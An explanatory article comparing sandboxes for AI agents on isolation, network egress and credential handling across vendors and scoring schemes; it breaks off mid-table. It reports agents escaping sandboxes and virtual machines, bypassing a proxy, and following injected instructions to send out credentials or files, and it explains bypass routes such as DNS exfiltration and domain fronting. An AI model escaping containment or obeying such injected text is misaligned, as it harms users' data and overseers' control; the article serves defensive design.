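# Sandboxes for AI agents: how platforms compare on isolation, network access and credentials

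## What an agent sandbox has to control

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, running commands, calling tools and reading the results until it has finished a task. Much of the code it runs is code it has just written and no person has read. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running such code, meant to keep mistakes and attacks from affecting anything outside it. Some companies rent sandboxes as a cloud service, some build them into coding agents, and others publish them as open-source software. The products differ mainly in how firmly they separate the code from the machine underneath (the host), which parts of the network they let it contact, and where they keep the user's passwords and keys while it runs.

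A sandbox sets limits on an agent that hold regardless of what the user approves or the model decides. An older safeguard is to ask the user before each risky step. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of such requests and gave each one less attention as they saw more of them. Safety instructions in an agent's setup files are no more reliable. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that these instructions act only through the model, so text that arrives later can override them.

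### One task and what can go wrong with it

This comparison uses one example task throughout. An agent has to fix a bug in a company's private code repository, install the packages the project depends on, run the tests and push the result. It works with two secrets: a repository token, which lets its holder read and change the code, and an API key for the language model, which lets its holder spend money on the company's account.

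NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run commands with the user's own permissions. Package managers often run scripts supplied by a package's author, so if an agent runs on a developer's laptop without a sandbox, one bad package can give a stranger's code access to every file the developer can open. That code might delete work, or alter a start-up file so that it runs again whenever the developer opens a terminal. The agent might also follow a hidden instruction in a project file and send the private source code to an outside server, which is harder to notice because everything on the laptop keeps working normally. Theft of the repository token poses the longest-lasting risk, because a stolen token works from anywhere until somebody revokes it.

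Running the agent in a strong virtual machine sharply reduces the danger to the laptop. But the source code has to be in the virtual machine for the agent to work on it, and if the token is there too and the internet is open, both can still be stolen. Closing the network helps prevent that, but if the agent runs directly on the laptop, a malicious package can still wreck files or plant something for another program to run later. Removing the token protects the token but not the source code.

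*A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (Luis Cardoso, 2026) distinguishes a sandbox's boundary, which the operator assumes an attacker cannot cross, from its policy, which sets what the code may access while it stays inside. *Agent Sandbox Architectures*, a personal research page, reports that vendors tend to sell the boundary and leave network rules and secrets to a configuration file that the customer may never write.

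### The kernel, and four ways to keep code away from it

The kernel is the central program of an operating system. It controls memory, disks and network hardware, and other programs must make system calls to it to open a file, start a process or connect to an address. When the agent installs a package, the installer makes many system calls, and the kernel carries out or refuses each one. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, an explainer from February 2026, puts the kernel at about 40 million lines of code. Because the kernel has full control of the machine, a flaw in any part of it that a system call can reach may let the caller take control of the whole host.

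*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) describes four layers between the agent's code and the host, from top to bottom: the code itself, the kernel that handles its system calls, a mediator (the software that sets up and polices the sandbox), and the host's kernel. The common types of isolation differ largely in whose kernel handles the system calls.

| Isolation type | Kernel that answers the code's system calls | What must fail before the code reaches the host |
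|---|---|---|
| OS-level sandbox (Landlock, Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The host's | The rules have a gap, or the host kernel has a usable flaw |
| Container (runc) | The host's, behind a restricted view of files, processes and network | The settings give too much away, or the container software or host kernel has a usable flaw |
| Userspace kernel (gVisor) | A separate program running on the host | That program has a usable flaw, and then normally the host kernel or the filter around the program has one too |
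| MicroVM (Firecracker) | A kernel of the sandbox's own | The virtual machine software, or the host kernel's support for it, has a usable flaw |

An OS-level sandbox is an ordinary process that the kernel holds to extra rules, such as writing only in the project folder and opening no network connections. It starts almost instantly, and the developer's own tools keep working in it. But the rules have to anticipate many ways of escaping. NVIDIA warns that many coding agents run hooks (commands tied to an event, such as the submission of a prompt) outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit the files defining those hooks may get its code to run outside the sandbox without exploiting a kernel flaw.

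Containers give a group of processes their own view of the file system, the network and the other processes on the machine. All containers on a host share its kernel, including the network code, so a flaw in how the kernel reads a malformed packet affects every one of them. A process can escape its container through a kernel flaw or through careless settings. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), language models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had planted in containers.

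gVisor places a program called Sentry between the code and the host. Sentry answers the system calls itself and passes few of them on, which means that an attacker who defeats it still has the host's kernel to deal with, and can reach only a small part of it. The price is some speed, and some programs do not run properly. NVIDIA prefers this to a fully shared kernel but considers its guarantees different from those of full virtualization, and potentially weaker.

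A microVM uses the processor's virtualization features to isolate the sandbox, which runs its own complete kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only the guest. The next barrier is the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that provides the guest's disk and network card. A microVM keeps this program small, which seems to help against strong attackers. In the test behind Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an agent using a model built for security work escaped an ordinary virtual machine more than once. It did not escape the Firecracker microVM, though it did freeze the host.

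The type of isolation depends on the engine, but customers buy a product that includes one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov distinguish engines from products because a product ships with a particular engine version and adds its own defaults. They found large differences between products with the same type of isolation.

### Controlling what leaves

NVIDIA's security team treats limits on outgoing traffic, or egress, as mandatory and a separate kernel as recommended. That ranking looks right for the bug-fix task, because an outsider who wants the source code doesn't need a kernel flaw if the agent's outgoing traffic is unrestricted.

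The agent needs to reach the repository host, a package registry and perhaps the model's API. An allowlist names those destinations, and the sandbox blocks everything else. The simplest rules specify IP addresses and ports. A firewall can apply them to any kind of traffic, but public services change their addresses. Large hosting networks also put many sites behind a single address, so a rule that allows the package registry may also allow unrelated sites.

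Domain names are a more natural way to write the list, but enforcing them requires a component that can read the name as well as the address. This is usually an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox through which all outgoing traffic must pass. Docker, for example, says that in its sandboxes a proxy on the host decrypts and inspects web traffic, other connections such as SSH need an explicit rule by address and port, and some kinds of traffic cannot leave at all.

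A proxy works as a boundary only if all traffic has to go through it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, once put a proxy in front of an agent to hide whose systems the agent was running on. The agent bypassed the proxy and connected to outside services directly.

How specific to make the allowlist is a matter of judgement. The allowlist shown in GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* contains GitLab's main site, all of its subdomains, one other GitLab service and two local names. With that list, an agent could push the bug fix but could not fetch packages from a public registry. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documents a system with a stricter rule in *sandbox network isolation*. Each host needs its own entry, and the system rejects any entry that covers all of a site's subdomains.

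Even an allowlist entry for an exact name may permit more than intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, and its allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files through that API to someone else's account. The virtual machine was not breached, and the proxy checked the destination correctly. Anthropic responded by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying that virtual machine's session token, and it now treats an allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at the address. On this view, letting the bug-fixing agent contact the repository host also lets it reach every other customer's public repositories there and use any upload feature the host offers.

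A sandbox has to control name lookups as well as connections. Before a program connects to a site by name, it sends a domain name system (DNS) query to a resolver to get the site's numeric address. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server controlled by the domain's owner. The query can therefore carry information out even when the firewall would block the connection that normally follows. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. That may not be enough by itself, because a trusted resolver will still forward queries about unfamiliar domains unless it is configured to refuse names that are not on the allowlist. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a set of containment tests, has separate tests for DNS and for bypassing a proxy.

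### Where the secrets sit

The repository token is usually stored inside the sandbox, in a file or an environment variable. Any program there that runs with the agent's permissions, including an install script, can then read it. An attacker who controls such a program gets the real token and can use it until it expires.

It is safer to give an agent a token that expires soon and covers only its task, such as access to one repository for one hour. NVIDIA suggests a broker that issues such tokens on demand. Anthropic does something similar in Cowork, where the user's credentials stay in the host's password store and the virtual machine receives a limited token for the session. That token can expire or be invalidated without affecting the user's login. A thief can still use a short-lived token until it expires, and copying a repository does not take long.

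A credential proxy keeps the token out of the sandbox. The agent sends its push with no credential or with a meaningless placeholder. A program outside the sandbox checks the push against the rules, adds the real token and forwards the request. The reply comes back without the token. *Agent Sandbox Architectures* notes that with a placeholder, an attacker who takes over the whole sandbox gets a useless string instead of the token.

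This prevents theft of the token but doesn't by itself prevent misuse. The agent can still request a push, and a proxy that approves everything addressed to the repository host will attach the token to a push that deletes a branch or adds a back door. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on how narrowly the rules define an acceptable request. The proxy is also new software in a sensitive position. In Anthropic's experience, the standard parts (the virtual machine software, gVisor and the system-call filters) were dependable, but the allowlist proxy that the company wrote itself failed.

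How the model's API key can be protected depends on where the agent's loop runs. If the loop runs outside the sandbox and sends only commands into it, the key can stay outside too. If the whole agent runs inside, its calls to the model need a key, a token or a credential proxy, like calls to any other service that requires authentication. Many rented cloud machines also have a metadata service, an internal address where the machine can get settings and temporary credentials. Code that can reach this address may find credentials that the customer never put in the sandbox.

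### Threat models

How strong these controls need to be depends on the threat model, a statement of who or what might attack, what they can do, and which parts of the system you trust.

Careless code is the mildest case. The agent misreads a bug report and deletes the wrong folder, or a test script fills the disk. An OS-level sandbox or a container will usually contain the damage, because the code isn't trying to escape. That assumption gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved, and it observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

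An outsider who injects instructions works through the agent's own permissions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic employee persuaded a colleague to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. The user had pasted in these instructions, but in the bug-fix task they could as easily come from a project file. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped Claude, by limiting egress and which files the agent can read; a better kernel boundary would not have helped.

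Unlike a developer working on a private laptop, a hosted service has to guard against hostile tenants, customers whose code may attack others on the same physical machine. Claude runs code for claude.ai users on Anthropic's servers, where the company says it is concerned with protecting its own infrastructure and keeping tenants separate. The type of isolation matters most in this case, because the attacker can be a paying customer with plenty of time to look for a flaw.

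A capable hostile agent has the skill of a good attacker and is already inside the sandbox, and all the controls have to hold at once. In *Sandboxing and AI*, Ashley Kingscote (2026) thinks off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's machine, but teams testing a model's hacking ability need a whole set of security systems around the model and should probably build their own.

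A test result applies only to readers who share the test's threat model. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume one organisation running untrusted code on its own machines. They leave out attacks by other tenants, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and leaks through the processor's hardware. A company choosing a shared cloud service therefore needs further evidence.

### The AI Security Institute's guidance

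AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published on 7 August 2025, gives a general method for making these choices. It accompanies Inspect, the institute's open-source software for testing models, and classifies isolation along three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code. The host axis covers how well the sandbox keeps the model from escaping to the underlying machine or damaging it. The network axis covers contact with outside systems, including the internet. Andronchik and Lokhmakov use this scheme to abbreviate their own threat model as TO.H2.N2.

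Stricter control on one axis can partly make up for looser control on another. A model that only answers questions, and cannot run code, needs little protection on the host axis. The bug-fixing agent needs a shell, so restricting its tools can do little to contain it, and containment has to come mainly from the host and network settings. AISI supplies plugins for different levels of risk: Docker containers to start with, Kubernetes for larger and more complicated set-ups, and full virtual machines under Proxmox for high-risk tests.

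There is no separate axis for secrets. One reason may be that Inspect runs the model's loop outside the sandbox and sends commands in, which keeps the model's API key out of the sandbox's reach. That design would not protect the repository token in the bug-fix task. SandboxBench comes closer to covering that risk, with separate groups of tests for escaping the sandbox, getting data out and discovering credentials.

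In August 2025, AISI said its main concern was accidental damage to infrastructure, and described models that attack their own sandboxes as a subject for future research. AISI's current Inspect documentation, *Sandboxing*, already warns against relying on a restricted user account inside a container, because a capable model may gain full control of the container anyway. According to the same page, Inspect turns off network access in the container settings it generates. A team that supplies its own settings, perhaps only to raise a memory limit, replaces the generated ones and gets Docker's default internet access back unless it repeats the restriction. The restriction applies only to programs in the container, so a web search tool, which runs elsewhere, keeps its connection.

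## What hosted sandbox platforms document

When a customer rents sandboxes, the vendor runs the engine and the host machines. The customer's program creates a sandbox, runs the agent's code in it and deletes it when the task ends. The vendor cannot know which servers the task needs or which keys it uses, so the customer is largely responsible for setting network rules and handling secrets, and gets the vendor's defaults if it sets nothing.

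Nine services document these controls in enough detail to compare. E2B, Daytona and Modal rent out computing for running code on demand. Vercel, Cloudflare and Deno host web applications and have added sandboxes for agents. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers sandboxes through its LangSmith platform. Google has two products. Cloud Run sandboxes start inside a service the customer already runs on Google's servers. GKE Agent Sandbox is for customers who run a cluster of machines under Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

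The comparison draws on E2B's internet access guide, Modal's *Networking and security*, Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)*, Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, Deno's security guide and LangChain's guide to the LangSmith authentication proxy. It also uses Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* and *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*.

These network controls change within months. In June 2026 Modal documented only an on/off switch and address ranges, but by November it had a domain allowlist in beta. At launch, Daytona's firewall could either block everything or allow up to five address ranges. It now allows up to ten ranges or 100 domains.

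The network guides give little detail about isolation. Deno uses microVMs and, according to LangChain's *Helping top teams ship great agents*, so does LangSmith. Vercel mentions a virtual machine but doesn't specify the kind. Modal offers two runtimes, gVisor and full virtual machines, with the same network controls on both. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE*, GKE rejects any deployment that does not specify gVisor. *Agent Sandboxing*, an online overview that reports no tests of its own, lists a dedicated kernel for each Daytona sandbox.

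The month in the table shows how recent the documentation is. "Not stated" means the guide does not cover the point, though the vendor may cover it elsewhere.

| Platform and date | Isolation type | Outgoing network by default | Finest access rule | Changes while running | Where secrets sit | Metadata service and private networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, Nov 2026 | Not stated | Open | Domain | Yes | Outside; a proxy adds them (beta) | Not stated |
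| Modal, Nov 2026 | gVisor or virtual machine | Open to public addresses | Domain (beta) | Yes, for rule types set at creation | Not stated | Default covers public addresses only; metadata not stated |
| Daytona, Nov 2026 | Dedicated kernel (second-hand) | Vendor's list on Tiers 1–2; open on Tiers 3–4 | Domain | Tiers 3–4 only | Not stated | Tiers 3–4 may allow private ranges; metadata not stated |
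| Vercel, Sept 2026 | Virtual machine | Open | Request | Yes | Outside; the firewall adds them | Default includes the customer's connected private network; metadata not stated |
| Cloudflare, Aug 2026 | Not stated | Open | Request, through the customer's own code | Yes | Outside, in the customer's code | Not stated |
| Deno, Aug 2026 | MicroVM | Open | Domain and port | Not stated | Outside; a placeholder sits inside | Not stated |
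| LangChain: LangSmith, Dec 2026 | MicroVM | Vendor's list for most non-Enterprise customers; otherwise open | Domain and port | Yes, where the customer controls the list | Outside; a proxy adds them | Refuses both on the hosted service |
| Google Cloud: Cloud Run, Aug 2026 | Not stated | Closed | On/off | Not stated; a flag at launch | In the parent service | Blocks both by default |
| Google Cloud: GKE, Sept 2026 | gVisor | Open to the public internet | Domain, with added software | Yes, in a published example | No cluster token inside; other secrets not stated | Blocks both by default |

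### Open and closed defaults

Six of the nine platforms let sandboxes reach the public internet until the customer sets a rule. An agent can therefore install packages straight away, but a malicious package can also send the source code anywhere.

A Deno sandbox created without options can contact any host. If the customer supplies an allowlist, Deno blocks every other host. An entry can be an exact hostname, a hostname with a port, all the subdomains of a site, or a single IP address. For the bug-fix task, the customer could allow only the repository host, the package registry and the model's API.

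Cloud Run sandboxes block network access by default. *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026), which announced a public preview on 9 July, gives the example of an agent tricked into running a script that tries to send data to a malicious server, and says the system refuses the connection. A program that needs the network has to add a flag to the command that starts the sandbox, and the flag allows all network access. flyingpenguin's *US Big Tech Agent Code Sandboxes Are Broken*, a commentary based on vendors' documents, calls this crude because the customer cannot permit one site and refuse another.

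Which default is better depends on the task and on how much the customer configures. A script that only calculates something from a file needs no network, and Cloud Run protects it even if the customer never thinks about egress. For the bug fix, which has to fetch packages, Deno can be more restrictive, but only if the customer writes a list limited to the hosts the task needs.

Daytona and LangSmith set default network access by customer type. On Daytona's lower billing tiers, sandboxes can contact only the "essential services" on a list the company maintains. The long list includes package registries and code hosts, but also Amazon and Azure file storage, the hosting services Heroku and Vercel, and Telegram's API. Anyone can open an account with most of these services, so an attacker could receive stolen source code through an approved domain.

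Customers on those tiers cannot override the list for a single sandbox, which appears to rule out a narrower list as well as a wider one. Customers on higher tiers get open access and can write their own rules. Once they do, essential services are no longer allowed automatically, and they have to list even GitHub. LangSmith's managed list works similarly for organisations below its Enterprise plan, and it replaces any list the customer supplies. By contrast, Vercel's *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan* announces that Hobby customers can use the complete set of rules.

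GKE Agent Sandbox's default policy lets code contact any public site but blocks private address ranges, the cluster's own DNS and the metadata service. A malicious package could therefore send the bug-fixing agent's source code to an outside server, but it could not collect Google credentials from the metadata service or probe the company's other machines. A customer who wants the sandbox to call Google's services under its own identity has to allow access to the metadata service with a custom policy.

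These protections also need something to enforce them. GKE Agent Sandbox builds on Agent Sandbox, an open-source project that also runs on other clouds. According to the project's example for Microsoft's Azure, a cluster without a policy engine silently ignores the network policy. The sandbox would then start normally but have more network access than its settings suggest.

### Address rules and domain rules

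A domain rule works better than an address rule for a package registry on a content delivery network, because these networks serve many sites from shared addresses. The platforms differ in how they identify a connection's domain.

Most traffic is encrypted, but a program opening an HTTPS connection normally sends the site's name unencrypted at the start, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). E2B, Modal and Vercel check that name against the allowlist. Modal also looks up the name's address itself instead of trusting the address the sandboxed code chose. Otherwise the code could give an approved name while connecting to a different server.

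SNI filtering can still be bypassed on shared infrastructure, because the encrypted request also names a site in its Host header, and that name can differ from the one in the SNI. If the delivery network uses the Host header, the request may reach a different site from the one the customer approved. Vercel's documentation describes this weakness, known as domain fronting. Many providers reject mismatched names, but Vercel's firewall does not by default. E2B also warns that allowing one hostname on shared infrastructure may open other destinations there.

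A platform can close the gap by decrypting the request. Daytona does this for every domain on a customer's allowlist and checks where each request is going. Vercel decrypts only where the customer has attached a special rule to a domain, and one such rule overwrites the Host header with the approved name. In both cases the sandbox has to trust the vendor's certificate authority, because the vendor's proxy presents itself as the destination. Programs with their own list of trusted authorities may fail to connect until the customer reconfigures them.

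Combining address and domain rules can make the domain rules ineffective. Modal admits traffic that satisfies either list, and Vercel applies the two independently, so allowing one very broad address range opens the whole internet even if the domain list is short. Daytona avoids this by accepting only one kind of list at a time. LangSmith matches a destination as specified in the code, so denying a range of addresses does not block a hostname that resolves to one of them.

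DNS lookups can carry data out of a sandbox. When an E2B allowlist contains a domain, E2B also allows all traffic to Google's public resolver at 8.8.8.8, and a deny rule does not block it. The customer can instead allow its own resolver or none. Without a resolver, programs can still reach the approved sites if the customer adds the sites' names to a file in the sandbox, because E2B routes web requests by name.

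Vercel applies the same domain list to DNS lookups as to connections, according to its *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. If a policy contains only address ranges, lookups are unrestricted, and Vercel acknowledges in its documentation that code can send data out through them. When a customer turns internet access off, Cloudflare sends all lookups to its own servers. Code in the sandbox then can't contact an attacker's name server directly, but the queries Cloudflare forwards could still carry data.

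### A secret's path through Deno

When a customer's program creates a Deno sandbox, it supplies the real model API key, a variable name and the hosts that may receive the key. Inside the microVM, the variable contains only a placeholder.

The agent's code reads the variable as usual and puts the placeholder into a request to the model's API. When the request leaves the microVM, Deno checks its destination against the hosts listed for that key. The model's API is on the list, so Deno replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. The API receives a normal authenticated request, and the key never enters the sandbox.

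A malicious install script can read the same variable and send it to an attacker's server. If the customer has left Deno's network open, the request goes through, but the attacker receives only a placeholder because the server is not on the key's list of allowed hosts. The script could also send the source code in that request, and Deno would forward it unchanged, because the key's host list controls only where the key goes. The customer needs the separate network allowlist to protect the source code.

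On E2B, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangSmith, the proxy adds a header containing the secret to each matching request. The code doesn't have to supply a credential, but some command-line tools won't start without a key. LangSmith lets the customer set a dummy value for those tools. In *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, Loganathan (2026) argues that keeping credentials out of the sandbox reduces their exposure through logs, files and malicious packages as well as prompt injection.

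The rule attached to a credential determines which sites can receive it. E2B accepts a rule covering every address that ends in .com, but warns that its proxy would then send the credential to every such site the sandbox contacts over an encrypted connection. Some platforms support short-lived tokens. E2B can create a new identity token for each request. In an example from LangChain, a program outside the sandbox obtains a short-lived GitHub token and adds it to the proxy's settings. LangSmith can also fetch a credential from the customer's server when a request needs one, and it rejects the request if the server doesn't respond properly.

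Cloud Run keeps secrets away from the sandbox without a proxy. The sandbox does not inherit the parent service's environment variables, and Google advises customers not to pass secrets in that way. However, the sandbox can by default read files in the parent's root file system, probably including any token a developer has saved there.

### Rules for single requests and rules that change

Vercel and Cloudflare let the customer examine the request itself, which could limit the agent to one project on the repository host.

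On Cloudflare, the customer writes a small program called an outbound handler, which runs outside the sandbox and can inspect, alter or reject each web request. Cloudflare's example rejects all requests except those that read data. Cloudflare (2026) announced in April that its sandboxes could also intercept encrypted traffic, with a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. Handlers receive only web traffic on ports 80 and 443, so code in the sandbox can bypass them by using another port unless the customer also turns off general internet access.

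Vercel's rules can match requests by path, method, query and headers. A rule can add a token to the requests it matches, but requests that match no rule still reach the domain without the token. To block those requests, the customer has to end the list with a rule that rejects everything else. LangSmith also checks paths and headers, but only to choose which credential to add.

Most of the platforms can change network rules while a sandbox runs. This suits the bug fix, because installing packages requires a registry but running the tests often requires no network. In an example from Vercel, the sandbox downloads its data, then loses access to everything except a model service while the agent works, then gets access to one storage address to deliver the results, and finally loses all network access.

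Platforms handle updates to a sandbox's network policy differently. On E2B and Vercel, a new policy replaces the entire old one. An empty policy blocks all traffic on Vercel but removes every restriction on E2B, so a programmer used to Vercel could open the network on E2B while trying to close it. Modal cuts existing connections that the new rules forbid, but customers can update a type of allowlist only if they set it when creating the sandbox. On LangSmith, a change to the organisation's policy does not automatically apply to existing sandboxes, even after they restart.

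Kubernetes can tie such rules to an identity. Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* shows this with two sandboxes on GKE, using Cilium, a networking program that can filter traffic by domain name. Only one sandbox can copy a repository from GitHub until the operator adds a policy for the other's identity. A customer could use this to give the bug-fixing agent access that other agents in the cluster lack.

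### The bug fix on Vercel and Cloud Run

Vercel begins with an open network and has detailed rules. Cloud Run begins with a closed one and has a single switch. To run the bug fix on Vercel with little more access than it needs, the customer has to:

1. Create the sandbox with a policy that allows only the repository host, the package registry and the model's API.
2. Attach the repository token and the model key to rules for their own domains, so that the firewall adds them outside the sandbox.
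3. Limit the repository rule to the path of the one project, and add a final rule that rejects other requests to that host.
4. Push the result over HTTPS, since the firewall cannot add a token to an SSH connection.
5. Remove the registry from the policy after installing the packages, and check that the update succeeded before the agent continues.

None of this limits what the agent can do inside the project, so the token's permissions have to prevent actions such as deleting a protected branch.

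On Cloud Run, the customer has to arrange the task around the switch. The agent's loop can run in the parent service, which keeps the model key there, and send commands into sandboxes. One workable order is to:

1. Enable sandboxes on the service, and copy in only the project's list of required packages.
2. Install those packages in a sandbox with the network on, and save the result as an archive.
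3. Delete that sandbox before fetching the source code.
4. Load the archive and the source code into a new sandbox with the network off, and let the agent edit and test there.
5. Copy the changed source files into a clean copy of the project in the parent service, and push from there.

The source code arrives only after the install scripts have run, because a Cloud Run sandbox can read the parent service's files and an install script with full internet access could steal the code. Pushing from a clean copy at the end protects the token. Git can run hook scripts stored in a project's folder, so a push from the folder the agent worked in might run the agent's code in the parent service, which holds the token.

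The Cloud Run arrangement is more awkward because an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another package has to go back to the installation step. But a forgotten network setting is easier to notice on Cloud Run, because the installation fails. On Vercel, the bug fix still works, so the customer may not notice that the sandbox has access to the whole internet.

### Documented controls and outside tests

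The table lists vendors' claims about their own products. The commentary by flyingpenguin compares these claims without testing them, and *Agent Sandboxing* relies on published descriptions. Researchers have also measured the isolation of E2B and Daytona on a test server, but checking how the hosted services control network access and protect secrets requires a different kind of test.

Koyeb's *Escaping GKE gVisor sandboxing using metadata* describes a flaw in a much older version of GKE, before Agent Sandbox existed. Turning on customer network policies disabled Google's block on the metadata service. Google fixed the flaw quickly after Koyeb reported it. The finding no longer describes the current product, but it suggests retesting a control after changing a related one.

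A customer can do much of this from inside a sandbox without attacking anything. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a guide from a company that sells a credential service, recommends trying both an approved destination and a forbidden one. If both fail, the network may be broken rather than restricted. The guide also recommends removing all production keys before testing, using servers the tester controls, and repeating the tests whenever the network policy or the sandbox's base image changes.

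A simple connection test can mislead on E2B, because the firewall accepts a connection to a forbidden server before deciding whether to let it through. The connection may appear to open even though no data reaches the server. A tester can conclude that the block has failed only after receiving a reply from the server, such as a web page or a completed encryption handshake. Isolation is much harder for a customer to check, since a realistic test would mean trying to break into the vendor's machine, which may be running other customers' code.

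## Published comparison tables and scoring schemes

Instead of reading nine vendors' documentation, a buyer can start with a published comparison. Some comparisons sort products by isolation type, some give scores, and a few include measurements. They can help a buyer make a shortlist, but they disagree even on whether a product runs containers or virtual machines.

### Sorting products by isolation

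Cohen and Fogel (2026) say they analyzed 14 sandbox products in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, written for Pillar Security, which sells security software for AI. They group sandboxes into four tiers: containers, userspace kernels, microVMs, and OS-level sandboxes (which they call "kernel-enforced capabilities"). Their product table has only eight rows and the text adds two more products, so the figure of 14 is hard to check.

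The article concludes that every tier has a failure mode, but it uses the term for two different kinds of problem. For containers and userspace kernels, it describes flaws that let code reach the host. For microVMs, it lists session limits, slower starts and memory use, and for OS-level sandboxes, it objects that they work only on a local machine. These limits might make a product unsuitable for a buyer, but they don't help an attacker get out. MicroVMs can fail as a security boundary too, but the article gives no example.

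Their advice on credentials is more useful. They consider a microVM that contains cloud credentials hardly safer than a container with the same credentials. They recommend microVMs for running code from untrusted users, but network isolation and limits on file reading against prompt injection. This fits Anthropic's conclusion from its exercise with cloud credentials.

The product table doesn't help much in following this advice. It has no column for credentials, and its network column lists "Limited" for E2B, which is too vague to check, and "Tunneling" for Modal, which is a way of making connections rather than a limit on them.

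### Scoring a product layer by layer

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by a developer writing as georgebuilds, proposes scoring seven layers of defence separately, so that strong isolation cannot mask unrestricted network access. The layers are compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, action governance and observability. Action governance limits what an agent may do with access it already has, for example by banning it from deleting a production database.

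The seven threats are data theft, supply chain compromise, destructive operations, movement to other systems, effects that outlast the sandbox, escape, and denial of service. The taxonomy classes prompt injection as a reason an agent might attempt something harmful rather than as a threat, and a sandbox has to limit the harm whatever the reason.

SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* contains the scoring manual, which rates products on three dimensions. Strength runs from 0 to 4:

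- 0: nothing enforces the control.
- 1: the sandboxed code can get around it.
- 2: a separate program enforces it, and the operator can change the rules.
- 3: the kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: a hardware boundary enforces it, or the thing to protect is absent from the sandbox.

Granularity is scored from 0 to 3, where 0 means no control, 1 means an on/off switch, 2 means a list, and 3 means rules based on the content of each request. Portability is recorded as tags, such as Linux or Kubernetes, instead of a number.

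One of Daytona's network options is an example of a strength of 1. Customers can route web traffic through their own proxy, and Daytona sets a standard variable in the sandbox that points programs to the proxy. A program that ignores the variable doesn't use the proxy, so Daytona advises customers to set a domain allowlist as well.

The table gives three scores for E2B. The first column shows the published score. The second shows the score under the manual for E2B's current network and secret controls, assuming the customer has set them up. The third assumes instead that the customer sets no network rules and passes secrets in as environment variables. In each score, the number before the point is strength and the number after it is granularity.

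| Layer | Published score | Current controls, set up | No network rules, secrets inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Resource limits | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Files | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Network | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Credentials | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Action governance | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Observability | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

E2B gets 4 for isolation because each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM. Its firewall gets 2 for strength because it runs outside the sandbox but the customer can change its rules at any time. The firewall also gets 2 for granularity because its rules are lists of addresses and domains.

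The credentials score has changed most. georgebuilds gave E2B 1.1 because the agent could read its secrets as environment variables. E2B's proxy, still in beta, can now add a secret outside the sandbox, and that kind of mechanism scores 4.3 in the manual. The 3 is generous, because E2B uses only the host name to decide which requests receive a secret.

The manual derives threat ratings from these scores by fixed rules. A product "addresses" data theft if files, network and credentials all have a strength of at least 2. E2B gets a "partial" rating with the published scores and "addressed" with the new credentials score. The scores reflect what a product can do once configured, and the manual only flags a weaker default. A buyer who sees the top rating for data theft and sets no network rules could therefore give the bug-fixing agent an open network.

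E2B is still rated "partial" even with no network rules and with the secrets inside the sandbox, because its file score is high enough. That score reflects how well E2B keeps the agent away from files on the host, and doesn't cover the company's source code, which is also inside the sandbox.

Some scores also depend on how the scorer classifies a feature. Daytona's *Isolation* describes placeholder secrets that work much like Deno's. The manual gives placeholder substitution a strength of 3 and an external credential proxy a strength of 4. Daytona's feature fits both descriptions because an outbound proxy makes the substitution.

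The taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. In one example, E2B provides the isolation, and a policy tool called Warden raises the scores for credentials, action governance and observability to at least 2. These combined scores may overstate the protection, because Warden's own isolation scores 2.1, the same as an ordinary container. If Warden runs inside E2B's microVM, an agent that breaks out of Warden could switch off its controls without escaping from E2B.

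SharedContext describes scores based on documents as preliminary and warns against treating them as a security audit. It also supplies ast-probe, a program that tests all seven layers from inside a sandbox. The program can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, and it may misidentify some virtual machines as unisolated processes. For network rules, though, testing the customer's own configuration gives better evidence than scoring what the product could do.

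### What LogRocket timed

LogRocket, which sells monitoring software for web applications, compares 15 platforms on start-up speed, isolation, persistence, programming tools and price. It timed five of them with a test program that created a sandbox, ran a command and confirmed that the command had run inside it. The program then paused the sandbox and measured how long the first command took after the sandbox resumed.

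| Platform | New sandbox | Resume |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 717 ms | 662 ms |
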